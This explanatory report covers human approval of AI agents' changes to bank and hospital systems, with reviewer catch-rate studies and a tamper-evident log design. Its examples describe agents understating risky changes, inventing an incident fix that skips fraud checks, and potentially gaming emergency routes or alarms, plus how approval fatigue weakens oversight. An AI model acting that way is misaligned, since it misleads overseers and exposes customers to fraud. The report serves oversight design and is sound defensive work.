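Suppose an agent describes a change as "minor tidying of card-fraud rules". A comparison tool finds that the change raises one rule's limit from £500 to £5,000 and deletes another rule. A second tool applies the new rules to last month's payments and finds that they would have released 1,140 payments that the old rules stopped, including 85 that turned out to be fraud. An analyst who reads these results first will question the word "minor", but she may only skim them if she has already read the agent's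 description.

AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, and highlighting what matters most to the decision. The reasoning can reveal that the agent misunderstood its task, but a fluent explanation can also make a bad change look sensible. The reasoning therefore belongs in a separate, clearly labelled part of the screen, below the differences.

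Hidden text in a change could also mislead a language model that decides whether the change needs human approval, so AWS advises organisations to base that decision on fixed rules.

### A sample request

After its first fix for duplicate payments blocked genuine ones, the bank's agent might propose a second fix. The banking app would create a new instruction number each time a customer presses "send", and the database would reject any payment whose number it already held. The agent's request might look like this.

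| Part of the request | Entry | Supplied by | What the reviewer should question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Payments agent 3, on a task set by engineer A | Pipeline | Am I independent of engineer A? |
| Exact change | Add an instruction number to the payments table and build a unique index, which rejects repeated numbers. Fingerprint begins 9f2c41ab | Pipeline | If the app loses its connection and tries again, does it keep the same number? |
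| Starting state | Table layout 212, Tuesday 09:10 | Pipeline | Will the pipeline check this again before release? |
| Test results | All 46 tests passed. The index took 40 seconds to build on 2 million records | Test system | **The live table has 180 million records. How long will the build take, and can customers pay in the meantime?** |
| Affected systems, according to the agent | Payment service | Agent | Why is this list shorter than the tool's? |
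| Affected systems, according to the tool | Payment service, fraud reports, accounting ledger | Dependency tool | **Have the owners of the other two systems tested the new layout?** |
| Expected effect | Duplicates fall from 30 a day to none, and genuine payments are unaffected | Agent | What will count the genuine payments that the database rejects? |
| Rollback plan | Delete the index and the instruction numbers, which takes two minutes | Agent | **Won't staff need those numbers to trace payments made since the release?** |
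| Release | Wednesday 14:00, all at once | Agent | Why in the middle of the working day? |
| Agent's explanation | "Routine and safe database update" | Agent | What evidence supports "safe"? |

The reviewer should send this request back. The live table is 90 times the size of the test table, so the index would take about an hour to build if the time grows in proportion. In some databases an ordinary index build blocks new records until it finishes, which would stop payments for that hour. Some databases offer a slower method that allows new records during the build.

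She could ask the agent to divide the work into steps. The bank would first add an empty column for the instruction numbers, then have the app fill it in for new payments, then build the index overnight by the slower method. Staff could check each step before starting the next. If something went wrong, they could remove the index and keep the numbers. All the steps should stay in one request so that the reviewer can see the intended result.

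### A bank whose agent writes fraud rules

The Financial Stability Board's June consultation describes a large bank with an approval gate of this kind. The bank's agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to catch them, and the bank's fraud analysts review and approve all new rules before they take effect. The board doesn't name the bank, but the details match an April announcement by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank, 2026).

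According to the Financial Stability Board, the bank's AI monitored more than 80 million signals a day, such as card payments and activity on its digital channels. The agent helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. The board also credits it with helping to cut fraud losses, which were over 20% lower in the first half of financial year 2026 than a year earlier.

The figure of 80 million signals refers to the AI systems that the bank had before it built the agent, and analysts don't review signals one by one. The three-quarters figure shows that the bank uses the agent widely, but "contributed to" could mean writing a whole rule or adjusting one number. Freas, Werry and Simon make a stronger claim than the board or the bank when they write in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* that the system "now drives" 75% of the rules.

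The evidence linking the agent to the fall in losses is weak. CommBank said only that its fraud detection technology had "played a role". In February, before it announced the agent, CommBank (2026) had credited the same fall to AI that screens payments and to warnings sent to customers. The bank has not said when the agent started running, so it may have been in use for only part of the period, or none of it.

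These figures don't show whether the approval step works, because losses could have fallen just as far if the analysts had accepted every rule without reading it. Better evidence would include how many proposals the analysts rejected or corrected, and how often the approved rules stopped genuine payments. CommBank gave neither figure in its announcement.

A small team of analysts may be able to manage the workload. CommBank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* (2026) reported in September that teams working with the agent had updated most of about 3,000 fraud rules "in recent months". If that means 1,500 rules in four months, they handled about 18 each working day. At half an hour each, that is nine hours of work a day.

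The bank also said that it had cut the time to implement a rule from days to minutes. That figure may cover only deployment after approval, but if it includes the review, analysts have very little time to find a fault. It is also unclear whether analysts approve updates as well as new rules. They should, because an update that loosens an old rule can let through as much fraud as a badly written new one.

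### Staged release, stop conditions and rollback

A bank can start releasing a new fraud rule with a shadow run. It applies the rule to live payments and records what the rule would have stopped, but lets the payments through. A hospital can test a new sepsis threshold the same way, by recording the extra alerts without showing them to nurses. A shadow run can't show how fraudsters or nurses would react, so a small live stage should follow.

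The size of that stage determines which faults the firm can find. Suppose a bank handles 2 million payments a day and gives a new version of its payment service 1% of them, or 20,000. A fault that blocks one payment in 1,000 would affect about 20 on the first day, but a fault that blocks one in 100,000 would probably affect none. The bank would need 15 days at 1% to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault even once, but only a day and a half at 10%. The payments must also be typical. If the bank starts with its own employees' accounts, it may miss a fault that affects only businesses.

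Automatic stop conditions limit the damage when nobody is watching closely. For the payment service, the pipeline might stop the release if more than one payment in 10,000 goes missing, or if payments take twice as long as usual. It should also stop if measurements stop arriving, since a broken monitor can look the same as a perfect release. The fairest way to judge the new version is to compare it with the old version running for other customers at the same moment, because yesterday's figures may differ for other reasons, such as payday.

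With too many stop conditions, engineers get used to overriding the alarms. If the pipeline watches 30 unrelated measurements and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will stop about a quarter of harmless releases. The pipeline should instead watch a few measurements that reflect harm to customers or patients, with limits set before the release. The approver should accept these limits as part of the request, and the agent should not be able to edit them or supply the measurements.

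The approver should also approve the rollback in advance. Otherwise the agent may write a new script during a failure, and someone may run it without reading it. For ordinary code, the pipeline can restore the old version automatically when a stop condition is met. For a database, it is usually safer to stop and call a person, because an automatic rollback could delete records customers have created since the release.

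### A log that reveals tampering

The pipeline should record each change, because an agent that keeps its own log can leave things out. AWS recommends recording who reviewed the request, when the notification was sent, when the reviewer answered, what they decided and whether the request was escalated. The two times can help identify approvals that were probably given without a review, such as one that arrives eight seconds after a 400-line request. Microsoft advises keeping these records apart from ordinary performance data, which more people can usually see and which firms may delete sooner.

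To make a log tamper-evident, the pipeline stores the previous entry's fingerprint in each new one. If someone later edits an approval, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate every later fingerprint and hide the edit. The firm can prevent this by copying the latest fingerprint every hour to a system that the log's administrators can't alter.

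People who run the gate should not also control its audit records. According to NIST's text on separation of duties, in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, staff who administer access rights should not administer audit functions. Another NIST control, given in an older wording in Tenable's *AU-9(5) Dual Authorization*, requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records that the organisation selects.

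Even a perfect log contains only the changes that went through the pipeline. In another AWS example, a developer opens a remote login route to a server while troubleshooting and forgets to close it. Comparing the old and new configuration files doesn't reveal the open route, because the developer never edited them. Comparing the files with the live system does. A bank or hospital should compare its files with the live system every day and send any difference without a matching approval to someone outside the team that runs the pipeline.

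## Approving changes during an incident

If nobody answers an ordinary approval request, the change can usually lapse without harm, because the live system is already working. During an incident, waiting does harm. When a bank's payments are failing, more customers are affected every minute that a repair waits for approval. The bank needs a faster way to approve changes, and people with the authority to use it.

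### Who decides

Many organisations put one person, called the incident commander, in charge of the response. Engineers investigate and suggest repairs, and the commander chooses which to make, which prevents several people from making changes at once. At night, the only engineer on duty may have to do both jobs. The commander may also need advice from outside the technology team. For example, a senior nurse can judge better than an engineer whether hospital wards can manage without the records system during a ten-minute restart.

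Some suppliers now offer an AI agent as incident commander. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that NeuBird's agent takes this role and calls people in when it needs their judgement. According to NeuBird's president, some customers were getting millions of alerts a day, and one was sorting its incidents in a chat channel with 900 members. An agent may well coordinate a response on that scale better than a person can, but someone the firm can hold to account should still decide whether to accept the risk of a repair.

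An EU financial firm may approve an emergency change after making it. In Article 17, the European Commission requires "adequate safeguards" for these changes, and procedures to document, re-evaluate, assess and approve them afterwards. The procedures also cover workarounds, so even a temporary fix needs approval. The article does not define adequate safeguards or set a deadline for the later approval.

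A firm could reasonably require a named person to declare the emergency, and could keep a short list of people who can authorise a change by phone. The repair should be as small as possible, and staff should know how to undo it. An AI agent may suggest that there is an emergency, but it should not be able to declare one, because it could then choose the shorter approval route for its own changes.

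Agents also affect who counts as an independent approver. If the only engineer on call writes a repair herself, it can't be independently approved until a colleague is available. If an agent finds the fault and proposes the repair without her help, she can be the independent approver, but not if she tells the agent which repair to make. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes a test in which the same person asked an AWS agent to carry out its plan and then pressed the approve button. That is fine for a demonstration, but an EU bank would need someone else to approve the change afterwards.

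### Emergency access

An engineer repairing a live system often needs more access than usual. Under Article 21 of the Commission's regulation, firms may grant emergency access only when someone needs it, and must keep it as narrow as the job allows and withdraw it "without undue delay" when the need ends.

The engineer might enter the incident number and receive administrator rights for two hours. The system alerts a second person, records what the engineer does, and removes the rights when the time is up. The bank also needs a sealed emergency login, often called a break-glass account, in case the login system fails. Staff should change its password after every use.

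HIPAA's emergency access rule requires "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). Such a procedure might let a doctor open an unconscious patient's record when the usual login has failed. It does not allow anyone to change the records system without approval, so a hospital needs a separate procedure for urgent changes. That procedure can use some of the same precautions. For example, the University of Rhode Island requires its healthcare units to define how authorised staff get access in an emergency and to log and audit that access.

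HIPAA also allows access only to "persons or software programs" that have been given access rights, according to eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*. An agent that can see patient data while repairing the records system therefore needs its own access rights.

When Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which handles incidents on the company's cloud service, lacks permission for an action, it asks a user for temporary access to act on their behalf. An engineer trying to end an outage has a strong incentive to approve the request, so a bank should limit the access engineers can grant.

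AWS's agent instead receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation, according to the documentation Takayama quotes. The customer also sets an upper limit on what the agent may do. AWS's ready-made limit allows almost everything except changes to accounts, identities and access rights, so a bank should write a narrower one.

### What incident-response agents do

Some agents only investigate and advise. PagerDuty's *Paige (SRE Agent)* describes an agent that reads logs, past incidents and runbooks (written instructions for common repairs), then suggests a likely cause and next steps. In an early-access version, it starts work as soon as an incident begins, alongside the on-call staff. The agent analyses only the first 2,000 characters of a note, so it could miss a warning at the end of a long one.

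AI agents can diagnose incidents within minutes. In an example from AWS, its agent took four minutes to find that a recent release was overloading a database, and within five it had suggested rolling back the release or adding capacity. AWS also reports that WGU, an online university, used the agent to resolve an incident in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. However, this is a single incident chosen by AWS, which sells the agent, and nobody can know how long it would have taken to resolve without the agent.

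AWS's product, now called AWS Ops Agent, has also been able to carry out repairs since 25 August 2026. AWS says the agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the rollback steps, and that "nothing runs until you approve". Some operations, such as deleting a database, are off limits even with approval. In Takayama's test, the agent added a missing network route but could not restore a database's blocked connection, because AWS had not put that operation on the list of those allowed. Firms should find such gaps in a rehearsal, since an engineer who discovers one during an outage has to make the repair by hand.

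Microsoft's agent for managing cloud infrastructure has two modes. In Review mode, an administrator must approve each change to the infrastructure. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts immediately and reports what it did. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents on live systems, but its incident response plans are set to Autonomous by default. A bank that accepts the default will have less oversight than Microsoft recommends. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails and post messages without approval.

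Microsoft suggests using Review mode for two to four weeks and then switching "patterns you consistently approve" to Autonomous. But engineers may approve consistently because the agent is reliable or because they have stopped reading its requests. A team may also see very few incidents of one kind in a month. If the agent handles five out of five correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

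According to Microsoft, the agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. An engineer who has approved ten restarts has learned little about whether the agent adds capacity safely. Approving a particular action in advance is therefore safer than approving whatever the agent decides to do about a slow server.

NeuBird has advertised human approval for every action. Its president told Stevens that the new product can help roll out a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds", subject to customers' "approvals and gates". No person can review a patch that quickly, so approval at that speed has to come from rules people set beforehand.

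AWS is working on a way to enforce such rules. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes AWS Greenlight, a preview service that uses mathematical proof to verify that an agent will stay within a company's rules. A proof might establish that an agent can never delete a payment record, but it can't establish that the company has thought of every rule it needs.

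### A payment slowdown at 02:10

Suppose a bank finishes releasing a new version of its payment service at 02:10. The new version checks payments for fraud much more slowly. Most payments still go through, but those to new payees, about 40 a minute, take so long that they fail. An alarm goes off at 02:12, and by 02:16 the bank's AI agent has correctly identified the release as the cause. What happens next depends on how much the agent may do without human approval.

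In the first version, the agent has to wait for approval. It calls the on-call engineer, who wakes up and logs in by 02:27. She reads the evidence and approves a rollback at 02:35. The rollback takes four minutes, so payments recover at 02:39. She may be half asleep, but she might notice something the agent missed, such as a security fix in the new version that the rollback would remove.

In the second version, the bank has approved certain rollbacks in advance. A program confirms that the release is less than a day old, that it did not alter the database, and that staff have practised returning to the previous version. The rollback starts at 02:16 and payments recover at 02:20. If the release contained a security fix, the rollback exposes the bank again, so the bank's conditions should exclude such releases. If the agent had blamed the wrong cause, the rollback would probably have done little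 damage, but payments would have kept failing.

In the third version, the agent invents a repair. It changes a setting so that a payment goes ahead if the fraud check takes longer than two seconds. The change takes two minutes, and payments recover at 02:18. Because payments are fast again, nobody investigates until staff arrive at 08:00. By then, at the same rate, the bank has sent 13,680 payments to new payees without a completed fraud check. If one in every 1,000 of these payments was a £2,000 fraud that the check would have caught, the repair has cost about £27,000.

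| What the agent does | Payments recover | Minutes lost | Failed payments | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for the engineer | 02:39 | 29 | 1,160 | More payments fail, and a tired engineer may approve without reading |
| Performs a pre-approved rollback | 02:20 | 10 | 400 | The old version may bring back faults that the new one fixed |
| Invents and applies a new fix | 02:18 | 8 | 320 | 13,680 payments go out without a completed fraud check |

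The invented fix saved only two minutes compared with the rollback. The bank can also speed up the first version without giving the agent more freedom. Payments recover at 02:35 if the alarm calls the engineer at 02:12, while the agent is still investigating, and at 02:28 if an engineer is already at her desk.

The choice is harder when there is no earlier version to return to, such as when an outside supplier's fraud check has slowed down. Applying the agent's fix without waiting would then save 21 minutes and prevent 840 failed payments. The bank could prepare a temporary measure for this case, such as letting the agent hold payments to new payees in a queue until the engineer decides. Customers would wait longer, but the bank would not reject their payments or send them unchecked.

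### When stopping does harm

A common rule lets an agent stop or reverse something on its own but requires a person to approve anything new. The reasoning is mostly sound, because people have already tested the old version of a system and stopping a faulty release limits the damage. But some stops and reversals are more dangerous than a small new change.

Even restarting a server can go wrong. Chen, Pham and McAlister describe a script that restarts servers when they fail. It works well when one server fails, but if a faulty setting makes every server fail at once, the script may restart them repeatedly and take down the whole platform. A cap on the number of restarts per hour would prevent this.

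Isolating part of a hospital's network can stop the spread of ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. It can also cut off laboratory results, scans and the central screens on which nurses watch several patients at once. A hospital might let an AI agent isolate office computers without approval, but require a clinician and a security specialist to agree before it isolates intensive care. Ransomware may spread while they discuss it, so the hospital should set a time limit in advance. It should also practise running each ward without the network.

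Halting a trading algorithm can leave a firm halfway through a trade. Suppose an algorithm buys £20 million of shares and then sells futures contracts to offset the loss if the shares fall. If an agent halts the algorithm between the two steps and the shares fall 2%, the firm loses £400,000. A safer stop would block orders that add to the firm's risk but allow those that reduce it.

Some firms also have a legal duty to keep operating or recover quickly. Under Article 24 of the Commission's regulation, central counterparties must be able to recover critical functions within two hours, and must complete each day's payments on time "in all circumstances". If an agent halts a central counterparty late in the afternoon as a precaution, it may breach the payments duty by evening. Trading venues must plan to resume within about two hours and lose almost no data, so restoring last night's copy of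 a database could breach the data requirement even if it ended the outage.

There is still a good argument for some automatic action, because attackers use AI too, and an attack that spreads in two minutes will be over before an engineer has logged in. In a 2026 joint statement, the UK's FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said firms should consider automated and AI-enabled defences that work about as fast as AI-driven attacks.

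A better rule is to let an agent act alone if people have tested the result beforehand and agreed when it is acceptable. Rolling back last night's release can meet that condition, as can a new change such as adding 20% more server capacity, but cutting off intensive care does not.

### Approving the change afterwards

The independent approver who reviews an emergency change afterwards is under some pressure to accept it, because by then it has usually worked. She can counter this by asking whether she would have accepted it as a normal change. In the third version of the 02:10 incident, she would see that payments were fast again, but she would refuse to let them skip the fraud check and would ask for a different repair.

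She should also confirm that nobody still has emergency access and that staff have restored any control they loosened. The next working day is a sensible deadline. If nobody has approved the change by then, the pipeline should keep alerting the system's owner until somebody decides. It should not remove the change automatically, since that could bring the outage back.

PagerDuty's agent saves details of resolved incidents to use in later ones. PagerDuty says the agent can also confirm that a fix worked, close the incident and write a new runbook. If the fix was to skip slow fraud checks, the agent may recommend it again in a later incident. The reviewer should therefore approve any new runbook separately, and correct the agent's saved notes if she rejects the fix.

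A permanent repair can go through the normal approval gate. In a demonstration by AWS, one agent diagnoses the fault and passes its findings to a second, which writes the repair. The only human step before release is a person approving the code. The approver should also check the diagnosis, because a well-written repair for the wrong fault will pass a review that looks only at the code.

### Reporting deadlines and evidence

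A 29-minute slowdown may not be serious enough to report. But if payments are still failing at 05:00 and the bank then classifies the incident as major, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires it to send an initial notification within four hours, by 09:00. Even if the bank takes longer to classify the incident, it must normally report within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

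The intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed. The bank must update it once normal service returns. The final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate report. Banks get no extra time for weekends on the initial notification or the intermediate report.

None of these deadlines requires a bank to ask its supervisor before making a repair, so they don't justify delaying one. The bank does have reason to review emergency changes quickly, because its intermediate report must describe the temporary measures it has taken, and its final report must give the root causes and say when it dealt with them. Without that review, the bank might report that a rollback ended the incident, not knowing that its agent had also changed a setting.

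Since 2022, US banks have had to notify their main federal supervisor of serious computer security incidents as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that one has occurred. Supervisors give a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages as one example, so a bad change can require notification even without an attack. Because the 36 hours start when the bank makes its determination, not at the first alarm, the bank should record who made it and when.

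Investigators also need to know why someone approved each change. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* recommends a single record of the evidence, the proposed action, the person who decided, the deadline for the decision, and what ran. The record should include the agent's instructions and the version of its model. Because an agent may respond differently to the same symptom, running it again may not reveal why it chose a particular repair.

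A repair can also destroy evidence. Restarting a server erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of an attacker's program. If there is any sign of an attack, the agent should copy the memory first, unless the delay would endanger patients or cause serious losses. Article 22 of the Commission's earlier regulation requires financial firms to keep incident evidence securely, and Article 12 requires them to synchronise their systems' clocks, so that investigators can tell whether the agent changed a setting before or after the payments began to fail.

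### Change freezes and routine emergencies

A change freeze is a period in which an organisation allows only emergency changes. A bank might declare one before Christmas, when it handles more payments and has fewer engineers at work. Freezing other changes to the affected systems also makes sense during an incident. If an agent adds server capacity during the rollback at 02:16, nobody can be sure whether the rollback or the extra capacity restored the payments. The freeze therefore has to suspend agents' pre-approved changes, except those needed for the response, and the release pipeline should enforce the freeze.

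Changes pile up during a freeze and may all go live on the first day afterwards, which makes it harder to trace a fault to any one of them. An engineer who misses the last day before a freeze also has a reason to call an ordinary change an emergency. Engineers have the same incentive all year round if normal approval takes a week and emergency approval takes an hour.

Neither Article 17 nor HIPAA sets a threshold for too many emergency changes, so a firm can start from its own record. Suppose a team makes 200 changes a month that need a person's approval, and usually six of them, or 3%, are emergencies. Chance alone would produce 12 or more emergencies in only about one month in 50, so the firm could open an inquiry when they reach 12, or 6%. A firm with no record might start at 5%, which is only a guess, and adjust it after a year.

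Small teams should look at figures for a whole year, because their rate for a single month can be high by chance. A team with the same 3% average that makes only 20 such changes a month will have two or more emergencies, a rate of at least 10%, in about one month in eight.

Agents can make these percentages misleading. If the first team's agent also makes 1,800 pre-approved changes a month, 12 emergencies are only 0.6% of the total. The firm should leave pre-approved changes out of the calculation. Otherwise, the emergency share will fall as the firm uses agents more, even if people are misusing the emergency route.

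Some emergency changes deserve an inquiry even if emergencies are a small share of all changes. These include a change with no matching incident, one that nobody approved afterwards, and the same urgent fix made for the third time in a month. An inquiry may find a good reason, such as a surge in security patches. If most emergencies were simple rollbacks, the firm could approve those in advance. If engineers were using the emergency process to avoid a slow approval queue, the firm should speed up the queue.

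The firm should also check whether an agent has changed the alarms. In an AWS example, the company's agent recommends that a login system's alarm go off after 3 failures in 5 minutes instead of 15 in 20. The earlier warning may be useful, but it may also turn brief, harmless faults into incidents. If the same agent is allowed to act alone during an incident, a more sensitive alarm would let it do so more often, so a person should consider this before approving the new setting.

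## How often reviewers catch a bad change, and how to measure it

An approval gate prevents harm only if reviewers notice harmful changes. In the earlier example of a bank's fee code, the gate was worth its cost only if reviewers caught at least 28% of the harmful changes. Few firms publish how often their reviewers catch such changes, so the best evidence comes from experiments on similar work, in which people approved an agent's actions, checked its code, or made diagnoses with faulty AI advice.

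Doubts about human review are older than AI agents. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Later medical results fit that pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

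### People approving an agent's actions

In the largest test, the AI company Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks with its coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. At that catch rate, the gate on the bank's fee code would cost £275 per change and prevent an average loss of £136.

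An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their review to the check would have helped little.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was announcing that the automated check would replace most permission requests. The testers also had little at stake because they weren't working on their own code. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and a subtle fault, such as a payment fix that blocks genuine repeat payments, would be harder to spot. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

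Reviewers did better in two smaller studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, and participants refused these 60% of the time. One of the seven was a harmless call to the airport, which most participants allowed. Excluding that call, the refusal rate was 68%.

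In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action caught 45% of the bad requests, while those with the most helpful screen caught 76%.

Faults in code can be harder to find, especially when the tests pass. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the visible checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 faults (39%). The rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so a catch rate means little unless we know how hard the faults were to catch.

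Participants were poor judges of their own success. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more informative, averaging 4.1 when they caught the fault and 3.5 when they missed it.

### Doctors with faulty AI advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

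Doctors in a more recent study resisted wrong AI answers better. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, looked at an AI system's answer and its sources, and could then revise their own answer. Overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. In 48 cases the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, and doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of them (65%).

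Other medical figures understate how often a wrong AI suggestion misleads reviewers, because the researchers divided by all cases, including those in which the AI was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in 7% of 560 assessments. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports strictly defined harm from adopting a wrong prediction in 0.2% of observations, or 12 cases. But only 120 of the 5,264 predictions were wrong, so the rate among wrong predictions was 10%. That is still a good result, though the pathologists may have got some of the other 108 cases wrong for different reasons.

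| Study | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One clearly dangerous command | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with basic Python or better | Faults in code that passed its checks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | Actions that broke the user's instructions | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |
| Yan | 34 people from outside the software industry | Actions that went beyond the task | 60% |
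| Chanda and colleagues | 46 doctors | Wrong AI answers to questions they had first got right | 65% |

An engineer at an approval gate could do better or worse than any of these groups. She knows the system, can ask questions and may have an hour to decide, whereas Anthropic's testers were interrupted during other work. But half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were bad, compared with perhaps one change in 100 at a bank, and people probably look harder when they expect to find something. Chanda and colleagues' doctors also wrote down their own answers before they saw the AI's, while an engineer rarely writes her own fix before reviewing the agent's.

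The medical results therefore apply best to changes where the approver can form her own view before seeing the agent's proposal. For example, a pharmacist could first write down the dose limit she would choose.

### Why reviewers miss faults

Reviewers can miss faults for several reasons, some much better supported by evidence than others. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that in 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias, or over-reliance on a system's output, to where people direct their attention.

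Reviewers miss bad changes partly because a run of correct proposals builds up their trust. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the drop remained after the researchers allowed for task difficulty. If one success can have this effect, a better agent may make its reviewers less careful, since an agent that is right 99% of the time often produces 100 good changes in a row. Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders are starting to worry about this.

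Anthropic's usage data also show people checking less as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share rises above 40% among experienced users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to a summary in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Checking less isn't necessarily careless, since they seem to be moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

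Too many requests cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each one. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users did so to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Attackers could exploit this fatigue, a danger that Google DeepMind has anticipated, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

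Asking for approval more often can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, not data from real people. But fewer requests do not guarantee closer attention. A second group in Yan's study first set rules for what the assistant could do, and so received 11 requests on average instead of 18. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous actions. Yan also recruited some of this group separately, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

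The evidence on lack of time is mixed. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but they may have used part of the extra time to fix it. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a direct test in which time pressure did not change how often pathologists gave up a correct judgement but did make the resulting errors larger.

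Reviewers with more expertise tend to catch more faults. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners resolved 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In a small simulation of breast imaging, more senior trainees were also much less prone to automation bias (*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*). The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. These findings are a reason to have a database engineer review database changes, although even the advanced programmers left 43% of the faults unresolved.

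The evidence on release pressure is the weakest, because none of these experiments gave reviewers a launch date or an impatient manager. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners handle permission requests, suggests that people may approve repeatedly because they need to keep moving, not because their trust is growing. In interviews before their experiment, a student told Dissanayake and colleagues something similar about rushed work, saying, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." A bank could check its own records for this effect by comparing reviews in the last hour before a release with reviews at other times.

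### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests were probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so these rates alone don't show that users review carelessly.

A reviewer's approval rate reveals little about how many harmful changes they catch. Suppose a bank's engineers review 2,000 changes a month, of which 1% are harmful. A perfect reviewer would reject those 20 and approve 99%. A reviewer who caught half of them would approve 99.5%, and one who never read anything would approve 100%. A reviewer who rejected 3% of changes at random would look the strictest, but would stop fewer than one harmful change a month on average.

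Hospitals have had the same difficulty with drug safety alerts. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Some overrides were dangerous, but many alerts were irrelevant to the patient, and the override rate alone doesn't distinguish dangerous overrides from justified ones.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Users may think harder about plans, or the plans may be worse. Researchers can't tell which without knowing in advance which requests are bad.

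### Measuring the catch rate with planted faults

A firm can measure how often reviewers catch a bad change by sending them bad requests that it wrote itself. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in agents' output, and Anthropic's study was in effect a large test of this kind.

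Someone outside the review team, such as an internal auditor, should write the faulty requests, preferably from the firm's past incidents. A bank might use a fraud limit with a missing zero, a rollback script that deletes customers' records, and a payment fix that blocks genuine payments. The set should include both easy and hard faults, since a team could catch every missing zero and still miss every flaw in the logic. Each request goes through the normal queue with a confident summary like one an agent would write.

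The planted changes must never run. The release pipeline can hold a secret list of their fingerprints and block them even if the reviewer approves. The firm should test this block with a harmless change first. If a hospital's staff install drug libraries by hand, there is no such block, so the hospital should run the test as a separate exercise on pumps that no patient is using.

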